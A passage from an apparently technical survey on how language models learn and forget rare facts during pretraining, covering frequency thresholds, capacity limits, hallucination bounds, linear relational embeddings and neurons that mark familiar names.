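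The early grouping may also result from the experiment's design. The team suggests that it developed quickly because it helped the model predict which phrasing would come next, perhaps since each person had a particular set of 20 training phrasings. In addition, every biography repeats the name in all six sentences but states each attribute once, so the name appears six times as often as any one fact, even though the same number of documents contain each. Even if the model did learn names before facts in this experiment, that would not show that names need fewer exposures.

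### Confident errors arrive with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who had never appeared in training. The best response to an unknown name is to assign each possible answer a probability that matches how common it is, which gives an error equal to the no-knowledge baseline. The model did this during the plateau. Soon after the plateau, as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its error on the unseen people rose above the baseline because it had begun to assign high probability to particular wrong answers.

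The model was nevertheless less confident about unseen people than about those it had trained on, and the team concludes that such hallucinations are detectable to some extent. The model's predictions therefore contain some information about whether a name is known. But the team measured this difference in predictions of attributes, which depend little on the individual until the model has learned some facts. If the model could already tell seen names from unseen ones during the plateau but did not yet use this to predict attributes, the measurement would not detect it.

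### Forgetting between exposures

The biography experiments repeat each person at short intervals. In the run with 83,000 people, each person appeared about every 650 steps on average, an interval of at most 43 million tokens. A fact stated 25 times in a pretraining run of two trillion tokens appears only once every 80 billion tokens, so the model has much more time to forget it.

Chang and colleagues measured this forgetting in their experiment with fictional passages. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo-7B from three saved copies, training the model on some passages once, others ten times in the same words, and others ten times in different words, with 100 steps between repetitions. Then they trained it on ordinary text for 1,500 steps and tracked the probability it gave to the correct words.

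Each exposure raised this probability by a similar amount, although the first had the largest effect. A copy that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained more than a 1-billion-parameter version. Repeating a passage word for word gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrasing it, but the model tended to forget repeated passages faster, and the difference had almost disappeared by the end of training.

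The gain, measured in log probability, fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the time since the last exposure. For paraphrased passages tested in new wording, the copy that had trained on 500 billion tokens lost about 23% of the original gain with each tenfold increase in time. The team extended the line and estimated that nothing would remain after 10^10.94 tokens, or about 87 billion. Together these figures give

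share of the gain remaining ≈ 0.23 × (10.94 − log₁₀ t),

where t is the number of tokens since the last exposure. The share is zero once t passes 87 billion.

The next table applies this formula to facts stated at even intervals in a run of two trillion tokens.

| Statements of the fact | Tokens between statements | Gain left when the next one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 billion | None |
| 25 | 80 billion | 1% |
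| 100 | 20 billion | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 38% |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 61% |

Forgetting could produce a threshold. If a fact returns before the model has lost the gain from the previous exposure, the gains can add up until the correct answer becomes the most probable one. If it returns too late, each exposure starts again from almost nothing. Training for longer on text with the same mix would not help, because the fact would appear more times but at the same intervals. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact, and propose it as an explanation for poor recall in the long tail.

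The threshold of 87 billion tokens is an extrapolation. It corresponds to about 21,000 training steps, roughly 14 times as long as the period the team observed, and forgetting might slow down before then. The estimate also depends on batch size, and fell to about 2.5 billion tokens with batches one sixteenth the size. The team tracked probabilities, not the answers the model would have written. They note that the real threshold probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the training text. Statements of a real fact also tend to come in clusters instead of at even intervals.

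Zucchet and colleagues' experiments suggest why this forgetting happens. When they trained a finished model on new people, its recall of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns barely changed. A much simpler network without attention behaved the same way. They concluded that new associations were overwriting old ones in the feed-forward layers. Overwriting might also explain why many one-off biographies did so much damage in Allen-Zhu and Li's mixture while repeating the same 1,000 people over and over did none, though neither team tested this.

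Forgetting could affect names and facts differently even if both fade at the same rate, because names appear more often. If the 3,000 documents naming Marit Oskendahl, the invented researcher from earlier, were spread evenly over two trillion tokens, her name would come up about every 670 million tokens and her employer about every 2.2 billion. Her birthplace, with 15 documents, would come up only about every 133 billion, which is beyond the estimated limit. The model would see her name again before forgetting it, but would forget her birthplace between mentions. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether recognition of a name also fades more slowly than recall of a fact.

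## Why would a model leave a rare fact out altogether?

A model may fail to learn a rare fact because it forgets each exposure before it sees the next. It may also lack room for the fact. A model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information, at most about 2 bits each in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and every fact competes for that space with everything else in the training text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) develops a theory of this competition and tests it on models trained on web text mixed with biographies of invented people.

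### Capacity as a knapsack problem

In a knapsack problem, a packer tries to fit the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. If the goods are divisible, like rice or flour, the best method is to pack those with the highest value per unit of space first and continue until the bag is full. In the theory, the bag is the model's capacity in bits. The value of storing something is how much it lowers the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

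The marginal value of a piece of knowledge is the fall in average loss from using one more bit of capacity to store it. Suppose an invented person could come from any of 1,024 cities, so her birthplace takes 10 bits to store. Once the model has stored it, the loss is 10 bits lower each time the fact appears in the text. If it appears once in every million tokens, the average loss falls by 10 millionths of a bit per token, or one millionth for each bit of capacity. A birth date takes more bits to store but lowers the loss proportionately more each time it appears. The marginal value of a random fact therefore equals its frequency in the text.

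Web text is different because the first bits of capacity spent on it go to grammar and common phrases, which help almost everywhere, and later bits help less and less. The theory describes this with a power law:

web-text loss = C + A·w^(−α),

where w is the capacity spent on web text, C is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove, and A and α are positive constants. If biographies make up a share r of the training text, the marginal value of capacity spent on web text is the slope of this curve multiplied by the web text's share:

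(1 − r)·α·A·w^(−(α+1)).

While this is greater than a fact's frequency, spending the capacity on web text lowers the loss more. A model with total capacity B that has spent all of it on web text has w = B, so the threshold frequency is

f* = (1 − r)·α·A·B^(−(α+1)).

The best model of that size stores nothing about facts whose frequency is below f*. Storing part of such a fact would use the model's capacity no better than storing all of it, because the first bit helps no more than the last.

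This also explains why learning could be sudden. If every biography appears equally often, all their facts cross the threshold at the same model size. Just beyond that size, each additional bit of capacity is best used to store more of the biographies, and web text gets more capacity only once the biographies are fully stored.

### What happens when a model doubles in size

If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, doubling the parameters multiplies the threshold by 2^(−(α+1)). The predicted exponent, α + 1, was 1.283, which would lower the threshold to 41% of its former value. The team measured an exponent of 1.152, which lowers it to 45%.

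Marit Oskendahl, the invented researcher, has an employer that appears in 900 documents and a birthplace that appears in 15. A model that stores only facts stated in at least 1,500 documents would leave out both. A model twice as large, trained on the same text, would have a threshold of about 620 documents by the predicted exponent or 675 by the measured one, so it would store her employer. Storing her birthplace would require a threshold a hundred times lower than the first model's, and so a model between 36 and 55 times as large.

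### Biographies mixed with web text

The team trained models from scratch using Pythia model designs. When they increased model size without changing the mixture, recall stayed very low up to a critical size and then jumped, so that a slightly larger model had memorised most of the biographies. When they instead increased the biographies' share of the text at a fixed model size, recall stayed near zero up to a critical share and then rose rapidly.

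Kandpal and colleagues' curves for real facts rise much more gradually. The two results are compatible, because some facts appear far more often than others in ordinary text. Each fact could have a fairly sharp transition, and the average over thousands of facts would still be smooth.

To test the power law on facts from Wikipedia, the team used PopQA, the set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. They used page views in place of frequency and defined the threshold as the popularity above which a model usually answered correctly. Larger models had lower thresholds, roughly as a power law predicts.

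This is weaker evidence than the biographies provide, because page views are only a rough guide to frequency and finished models differ in their training text as well as their size. Larger models could also have a lower threshold for other reasons, such as gaining more from each exposure, as the larger model did in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

### A number of exposures or a share of training?

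Whether a model stores a fact depends on more than how often it sees the fact, so longer training may not be enough. The team kept training a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture with a low share of biographies. After each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, the model still recalled almost nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which trained on biographies alone, had learned far more after 1,000 appearances.

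Another test varied the biographies' share of the training text while keeping the number of passes through them equal. Accuracy was 0.5% when biographies made up 20% of the text, 39.7% at 40%, and 87.1% at 80%. The model with the lowest accuracy had trained for four times as long as the one with the highest, and all the additional text was from the web.

These results rule out a fixed number of exposures that applies to every mixture. They fit the capacity theory, in which a fact's value depends on its share of the training text, because training for longer on the same mixture doesn't change that share. However, a lower share also gives the model more time to forget, since at 20% it trains on four times as much text between appearances of a biography as at 80%.

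Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested whether the gaps between a task's examples affect learning, apart from the task's share of the training data. They inserted small artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, into the pretraining text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In one set of runs, the comparison task's overall frequency stayed the same, but its examples appeared either one per batch or in groups of up to 100, with correspondingly long gaps between groups. The longest gaps led to worse learning, so the task's share of the data was not the only factor.

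Huang and colleagues' work also suggests how ordinary training, which doesn't explicitly solve a packing problem, could produce a similar result. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and contribution to the task. When they trained such networks, narrow ones learned part of a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it because updates for common tasks changed the same parameters. Wider networks soon made little error on the common tasks, so updates for those tasks became small and what the network had learned of the rare task lasted until it next appeared. On this account, limited capacity and forgetting are closely connected. However, they studied tasks with a general rule to learn, and arbitrary facts may behave differently.

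The number of exposures still matters when the share is high enough. In Allen-Zhu and Li's mixture, more exposures removed most of the damage done by the one-off biographies, even though the tested people's share of the text stayed the same. Under the capacity theory, this may be because a model gains almost nothing by storing facts that appear only once, so those facts would not have competed for space in the long run, whereas web text contains patterns that remain worth learning.

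Within a single corpus, a count of 1,500 documents is also a fixed share of the whole. But if a developer doubles the amount of text without changing the mix, every fact's count doubles while its share stays the same. If a model needs a fixed number of documents to learn a fact, it should now learn rarer facts than before. The capacity theory predicts that a model of the same size, trained for long enough, will leave out the same facts as before.

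### Two ways to make facts worth storing

If frequency determines what gets stored, a developer can help a small model by stating fewer facts more often. The team tested this by randomly removing some biographies while keeping the overall share of biographical text the same. Removing half of them doubles how often each remaining person appears. The model then learned about more people in total, even though it could learn nothing about those removed. The method helps only when the full set is below the threshold, since otherwise it removes facts the model would have stored. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites later work in which removing data also helped models use limited capacity better.

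The other remedy was to add shorter, rephrased versions of the biographies to the training text. A shorter version states the same facts in fewer tokens, so the same amount of text can state each fact more often. This also raised recall, without excluding anyone. The original biographies may still have been necessary, because in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments models learned less from compact fact sheets than from ordinary documents.

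### Could a name be worth storing when its facts are not?

The same reasoning suggests why a model might learn a person's name but omit most facts about them. Knowing Marit Oskendahl's name helps a model predict "Oskendahl" after "Marit" in 3,000 documents, while knowing her birthplace helps in only 15. If marginal value equals frequency, a bit used to store her name is 200 times as valuable as a bit used to store her birthplace. Repeats of the name within a document add little value, since the model can copy it from the earlier text. But the name may also be valuable because it helps the model predict other words, such as the terms used in her field.

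This is an inference, because the experiments with biographies measured recall of attributes, not recognition of names. A model could also learn to predict the tokens of a name without developing a familiarity signal.

The inference also depends on the name and the fact having unequal counts. The colleague from the earlier example is named in only 40 documents, all of which state his employer. One bit marking his name as familiar would take up less space than his employer, but a knapsack problem favours a small item only if it is worth more for its size, and that bit does little to lower the loss. When the name and the employer appear equally often, the theory gives no clear reason to store the name and leave out the employer.

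Names and attributes still differ in that a model has to attach an attribute to something. It can learn a name without a birthplace, but it can't use a birthplace without some way to pick out the person. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) calculates the extra memory needed to record which questions the stored answers belong to. If a model knows the answers to n out of N possible questions, this extra memory in bits is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose n items from N. Once a model has stored the name, however, each attribute takes up only its own bits. The dependence of facts on names does not make names worth storing at a lower frequency.

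The 70-million-parameter model would have been a good place to look for a difference between recognising names and recalling facts, because each biography contained both the name and the attributes. If that model had recognised names after 3,000 appearances but recalled almost no facts, names appearing in more documents than facts could not have explained the gap.

### The bound for facts seen exactly once

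Limited capacity can't explain errors about facts that the training text never states. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on such errors that applies even to a model with unlimited memory. This bound extends an earlier one, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know".

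The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Its assumptions are:

- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely possibilities and independently of all other answers, so no pattern can help.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training data contain N examples, each consisting of a question followed by either the correct answer or "I don't know", with no errors.
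- New questions come from the same distribution as those in training.

Let s be the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. Let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the distribution that produced the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining usually makes δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling these probabilities.

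"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The full bound is lower because it subtracts correction terms, which matter for small data sets. With the same 20% of facts, 364 wrong dates per person and no calibration error, the bound is 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

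The unavoidable errors are about facts the model has never seen, and the singletons are used to estimate how common those are, by a method of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample concern questions that occur only once in it, about a fifth of new questions will be missing from the sample altogether. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate no higher than about s. Its error rate would be higher if it also missed the facts it had seen once. One exposure is therefore enough in this setting, and the bound does not imply that a model must see a fact twice to get it right.

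The 2023 version relied on different assumptions, including that no unseen fact is much more likely than the average one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without such an assumption, one form of the bound has an error term that grows with the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They contrast one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not produce the same unavoidable errors. Models also rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in training text.

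The bound applies to calibrated pretrained models. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which makes it less calibrated in this sense but avoids the errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database and otherwise declined to answer.

### Too little evidence or too little room

Kalai and colleagues' bound describes a limit of evidence, since the text does not contain the answer. The knapsack theory describes a limit of capacity, since the text contains the answer but the model has no room worth giving it. Wang and colleagues combined both limits in one formula. Suppose that each question has K equally likely answers, that the model has seen the answers to a fraction q of the questions, and that it has b bits of memory for each answer it has seen. Then

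error rate ≥ q·D(b) + (1 − q)(1 − 1/K),

where D(b) is the lowest error rate that b bits per answer allow. It falls to zero when b reaches log₂ K, the number of bits needed to store an answer exactly.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and has seen the answers to 600 of them in training. With at least 3.32 bits of memory per answer, it can get all 600 right, but it must guess the other 400, so its overall error rate is at least 36%. With only one bit per answer, it must also get about 42% of the 600 wrong, which raises the overall error rate to at least 61%. More memory could remove these additional errors, but the original 36% would remain unless the model were trained on more text.

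Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, an existing open model, by training it on random facts about made-up entities. They trained only a small set of added parameters and varied the size of that set. As the number of facts grew, the model made more errors on facts it had trained on, but with more added parameters it learned more facts before its errors increased. The number of added parameters is only a rough proxy for memory, because the training method also affects how much a model can store.

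*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that models have far less memory for random facts than their parameter counts suggest, because structured knowledge takes up most of their capacity. It also shows that even the best use of limited memory gives some false statements high confidence. A model that has left a fact out may therefore give a confident wrong answer.

The bound on unseen facts does not apply to Oskendahl's birthplace, because 15 documents state it. If a model fails to learn it, a much larger model trained on the same documents might still do so. If no document stated where she was born, even a larger model could only guess from clues such as her name, or decline to answer.

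## Is there a count above which facts become reliable?

Several studies of models trained on ordinary text report a frequency above which factual knowledge becomes more dependable. Their figures range from about 90 to several thousand, but the researchers counted different things and ran different tests. One set, from Merullo and colleagues, concerns the form in which a model represents facts.

### Linear relational embeddings

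To complete the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", a language model turns the words into lists of numbers and updates those lists layer by layer. Let s be the list at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. Let o be the list at the end of the sentence in the final layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers of complicated computation lie between the two, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

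o ≈ βWs + b,

where W is a matrix (a grid of numbers), b is a fixed list and β is a scaling factor. This formula is called a linear relational embedding. The same W, b and β have to work for every musician, so putting in the list for Cat Stevens should give "guitar".

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied this method to current language models and scored it in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the formula and the model predict the same next token. Causality is how often an edit calculated from the formula changes the model's answer as intended. For example, a researcher works backwards through W to find the change in s that should replace "trumpet" with "guitar", makes that change inside the model, and checks whether the answer switches.

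Merullo and colleagues relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may give the same answer to almost every question, and a formula that always produced that answer would score well on faithfulness.

### A thousand co-occurrences, on average

The team studied 24 relations, such as a country's largest city and a company's chief executive. For each relation, they fitted the formula on eight examples and averaged the co-occurrence counts of all the pairs. They tested OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. They also tested the finished GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile.

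Average causality was above 0.9, which they treated as nearly perfect, for relations whose pairs appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the pair appeared together, 0.66 with how often the subject appeared and 0.59 with how often the object appeared. The pair count was therefore a better predictor than the name count, as it was in Kandpal and colleagues' study of recall.

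The same thresholds applied throughout training. A relation whose pairs reached 1,000 co-occurrences within the first 41 billion tokens was about 50 times as common in the text as one that took 2 trillion tokens, yet both could be expected to have high causality at that count. This suggests that the number of co-occurrences matters as well as their share of the text, which the capacity theory emphasises. The evidence is rough, though, because some relations had high causality at much lower counts.

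Merullo and colleagues do not conclude from three models that the smallest model needs the most co-occurrences, although that would make sense. They also do not claim that frequency causes the linear structure, since testing this would require retraining models on altered text.

### Why these are not minimums for recall

Each threshold is an average over a whole relation. If one pair in a relation appears together 9,100 times and nine others appear together 100 times each, the average is 1,000, although no pair has a count near 1,000.

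A model can also recall facts without this linear structure. After seeing five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was 44%. Merullo and colleagues found that they could fit the formula about as well on examples the model got wrong as on examples it got right. The formula therefore seems to describe how the model handles a type of question, whether or not it knows each answer.

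In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. They chose 22 countries for which the model correctly named both the capital and the largest city. The linear formula reproduced only 12 of the capitals and 12 of the largest cities. It did better on the nine countries from the standard data set than on the other 13, which appear less often in text, so rarity may weaken the linear structure even when the model can still recall the fact.

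Frequency was also a weaker predictor in their study. Across 28 relations, faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with the co-occurrence count, 0.57 with the object's count and 0.14 with the subject's. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the team measured faithfulness instead of causality and used rank correlations. How strongly the model's internal activity already pointed to the answer when the prompt contained only the subject and the words "is known for" was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74.

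Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequencies from the linear structure. For relations left out of the fitting, their estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were barely better than always guessing the average. The estimates for an object could also vary greatly with the subject. The training text named Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Estimates like these are too noisy to set a minimum count for a single fact.

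### Citations of a paper

A paper's citation count roughly indicates how often its details appear in training text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) used citation counts to study references that GPT-4.1 wrote without web access. The model listed five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Niimi checked all 100 references by hand and took the citation counts from Google Scholar. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

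Niimi used a text-comparison model to score how closely each reference to a real paper matched the correct one, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores against the logarithm of the citation count. The curve's midpoint was at about 90 citations. There was also a cluster of nearly perfect references, in which the least-cited paper had 1,248 citations. Niimi treats the range between these figures as a transition from making up details to recalling them, and describes papers above 1,248 citations as memorised almost word for word.

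The evidence for that upper threshold of 1,248 citations is weak. It is the citation count of the least-cited paper that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly, which does not show that the model reproduced more-cited papers equally well. Niimi gives four examples of faulty references, all for papers with more than 1,248 citations, including one with 19,612. The fitted curve also rises very gradually. Calculated from its constants, it reaches 10% of its full height at about 1 citation, 80% at 1,248 and 90% at about 6,000.

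GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals, which improved only from about 1,000 citations. This pattern resembles recognising a name without knowing the facts about it. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, whereas journal names appear mostly in reference lists. If so, the difference in how often each detail appears would be enough to produce the pattern, even if every detail needed the same number of exposures.

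Accuracy on the publication year had no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year based on when research on the topic was most active. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four faulty references that Niimi gives as examples are dated 2023, but none of those papers came out that year.

### The size of a topic

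A threshold measured in one model may be far too high or too low for another. *Predictable Confabulations*, the May 2026 study that combined model size and topic size in one formula, allows a rough estimate of how much the threshold varies between models. Its main analysis covers 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The team asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 scholarly works, to energy, with 8.6 million. An automated checker scored each reference for accuracy, another language model scored it for relevance, and the team multiplied the two scores to measure quality.

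With P in billions of parameters and S as the number of works on the topic, the fitted formula is

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Model size alone explained 42.1% of the variance, and topic size explained a further 17.8%. The remaining 40% reflects other differences, such as how developers trained models of the same size.

The S-shaped curve starts low and flat, rises, then levels off. In the low part, models mostly fill in a template. For example, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different dates. In the rising part, quality increases steadily with the logarithms of model size and topic size. The checker fully verified 30% of references from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Many of the rest named a real paper but got some of its details wrong.

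Near the ceiling, improvements become smaller because most references are already right. The largest closed models scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85, so the true ceiling may be higher. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

One way to define a threshold is the topic size at which the formula predicts a quality of 0.5. That is about 240 million works for a model with 8 billion parameters, 220,000 for one with 70 billion, and 800 for one with 405 billion. None of the topics came close to the 240 million works the smallest model would need. Even for a single model, topic size would have to grow by nearly ten orders of magnitude for quality to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

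In the same study, the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This fits the idea that larger models can recall papers that are mentioned less often. However, in both this study and Niimi's, the models generated their own lists of papers, so the results describe the papers each model produced most readily. A test on papers chosen independently of the model would probably give lower scores.

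### Why the figures don't combine

The table sets these figures beside two from studies discussed earlier.

| Study | What was counted | What was tested | Model | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Training sequences containing both subject and object, averaged over a relation | Average causality above 0.9 | OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| Merullo and colleagues | The same | The same | OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |
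| Merullo and colleagues | Documents containing both, averaged over a relation | The same | GPT-J | About 2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Documents containing both | Correct answers to questions in English | OLMo-7B | 108, the best single cut-off |
| Niimi | Citations of a paper | Similarity to the true reference | GPT-4.1 | 90 (midpoint) and 1,248 (lowest count in the near-perfect cluster) |
| *Predictable Confabulations* | Scholarly works on a topic | Accuracy and relevance of references | 16 dense models | About 220,000 at 70 billion parameters and 800 at 405 billion, for a quality of 0.5 |
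| *From Data to Knowledge* | Wikipedia sentences containing both | Choosing the right answer from a list | Eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters | No threshold, but 79% to 89% accuracy at 1,024 sentences or more |

Counts by document and by training sequence can be compared, since Merullo and colleagues found that the two gave similar results for pairs in OLMo's training text. Counting by sentence is stricter, because two names in the same sentence are more likely to be related than two names in the same long document. *LMEnt* counts shorter chunks of text instead of whole documents for its own models.

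Citation counts can't be converted into any of these units. A citation is one mention in another scholarly work, which may not be in the training text. Blogs and course notes can also mention a paper many times without adding to its citation count.

Topic size is even less like a count of exposures, and doubling a model's size reduces the required topic size much more than the required frequency. In the experiments that mixed biographies with web text, doubling the parameters lowered the threshold frequency to about 45% of its former value. The formula in *Predictable Confabulations* implies that doubling them lowers the topic size needed for a given quality to about 11%. We would expect a gap in this direction if a topic's literature grows much faster than the number of mentions of any one paper in it.

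Liu and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues studied the same 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo and counted pairs in the same corpus, yet one group's figure is 108 and the other's is about 1,000. The difference between counting documents and counting sequences is too small to explain this gap. Liu and colleagues looked for the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed, while Merullo and colleagues looked for the average count above which their edits nearly always worked. If Merullo and colleagues had accepted a causality score of 0.8 instead of 0.9, their figure would probably have been lower.

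The difficulty of the test matters too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared the least popular fifth of its facts with the most popular fifth. The models had encoded the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the rare ones directly. A model may therefore need to see a fact much more often to answer a plain question about it than to encode it.

None of these studies measured how many mentions a name needs before a model treats it as familiar, so we can't use their figures to calculate how many more mentions a model needs to recall facts about a name than to recognise it.

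### A step or a slope?

When researchers plot accuracy against frequency for ordinary facts, they usually see a slope. *From Data to Knowledge* fits a continuous curve to the results of eight models trained on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For the most accurate of them, a Llama-style model with 360 million parameters, the formula is

accuracy = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^0.12,

where x is the number of sentences that mention both the subject and the object. This gives 12% for facts with no such sentences, 34% at 10 sentences, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. The formula is too pessimistic about common facts, since the model actually got 85% right among those with at least 1,024 sentences. But that still leaves about one in seven wrong, on a test in which the model only had to choose from a list.

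A smooth average can still hide sharp thresholds for individual facts. Suppose each fact has its own threshold, a document count below which a model never recalls it and above which it always does. If these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 documents, the model will recall a third of the facts that appear in 100 documents and two thirds of those that appear in 1,000. A plot of accuracy would rise steadily, even though no fact was partly learned. The thresholds could differ for many reasons, including how consistently the fact is worded and how many similar facts compete with it.

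Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose a similar account of a model's overall prediction error in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suggest that a model acquires knowledge and skills in separate chunks, starting with the ones it uses most often. If the frequencies of the chunks follow a power law, the error falls smoothly as the model grows, even though it gains each chunk all at once. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work that found sudden improvements in particular groups of examples, which the average over all examples had hidden. The jump in recall of the invented biographies, which all appeared equally often, also fits this account.

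But the smooth curve could also arise without any sharp thresholds. If every fact that appears in 100 documents has a one-in-three chance of being recalled, accuracy at that frequency will again be a third. Training several models on the same text in the same order, but from different random starting parameters, could help distinguish the two explanations. The models should recall the same third of the facts if each fact has a fixed threshold, and different ones if recall depends largely on chance. The studies in the table did not include this test.

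Observations during training suggest that crossing a threshold is not always permanent. *LMEnt* compared models every 20,000 training steps and found that they kept both learning and forgetting facts. The rise and fall in probability that Chang and colleagues measured was also gradual.

A gradual change in probability can change a model's answer abruptly. Suppose that Marit Oskendahl was born in Bergen, and that a model gives Bergen a probability of 0.30 and Oslo 0.31. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will wrongly say Oslo. One more exposure to the fact might raise Bergen to 0.32, which would make the answer right. If Oslo had started at 0.50, the same exposure would not have changed the answer. The count at which a model starts to get a fact right therefore depends partly on how probable the competing answers are.

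## What marks a name as familiar inside the model?

A model's answers don't show how it processes a name, so researchers examine the model's internal activity while it processes the name, then change parts of that activity to see whether the answer changes. Ferrando et al. and Lindsey et al. used this approach to find features that respond to familiar names and influence whether a model answers or declines. Both teams drew on earlier work on how models recall facts.

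### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

Attention gathers the name at its last token, here "Music", and early feed-forward layers add what the model associates with it. To see what these layers had added, the team converted the activity at that position into token scores and checked how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. In the later layers, nearly half did. For Iron Man, GPT-2's tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut the share of tokens found in the passages by about 88%, while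 switching off attention instead cut it by less than 30%.

The model then must move one attribute to the end of the sentence, where it predicts the next word. Information about the relation ("is owned by") arrives there first. Attention heads, units within an attention layer, then extract the attribute from the name. When the team blocked attention from the final position to the name in the middle and later layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. In 68% of GPT-2's sentences, at least one attention layer ranked the model's answer above every other token. At the name, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were selecting one attribute from many.

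Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier words, so when a sentence begins with a name, the activity at the name can't depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about an owner or a founder. A single familiarity signal there could reflect how much the model has stored about the entity, but not whether it has stored the particular fact it will need.

This account of recall is a simplification. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that the model reaches the right answer by adding together the contributions of several independent mechanisms. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results don't show which step fails when a fact is missing.

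For famous names, the early steps may depend on very few neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) tested 200 popular entities, looking for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, 99% of the best candidates were in the first six layers. When they reversed the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama, a measure of the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. They found a similarly selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities.

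The team also took 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, and replaced the name in each with the letter X. They gave X the average activity of an entity and activated one neuron there. When they activated the right entity's neuron, the first token of the correct answer was among the model's five most probable tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% for another entity's neuron.

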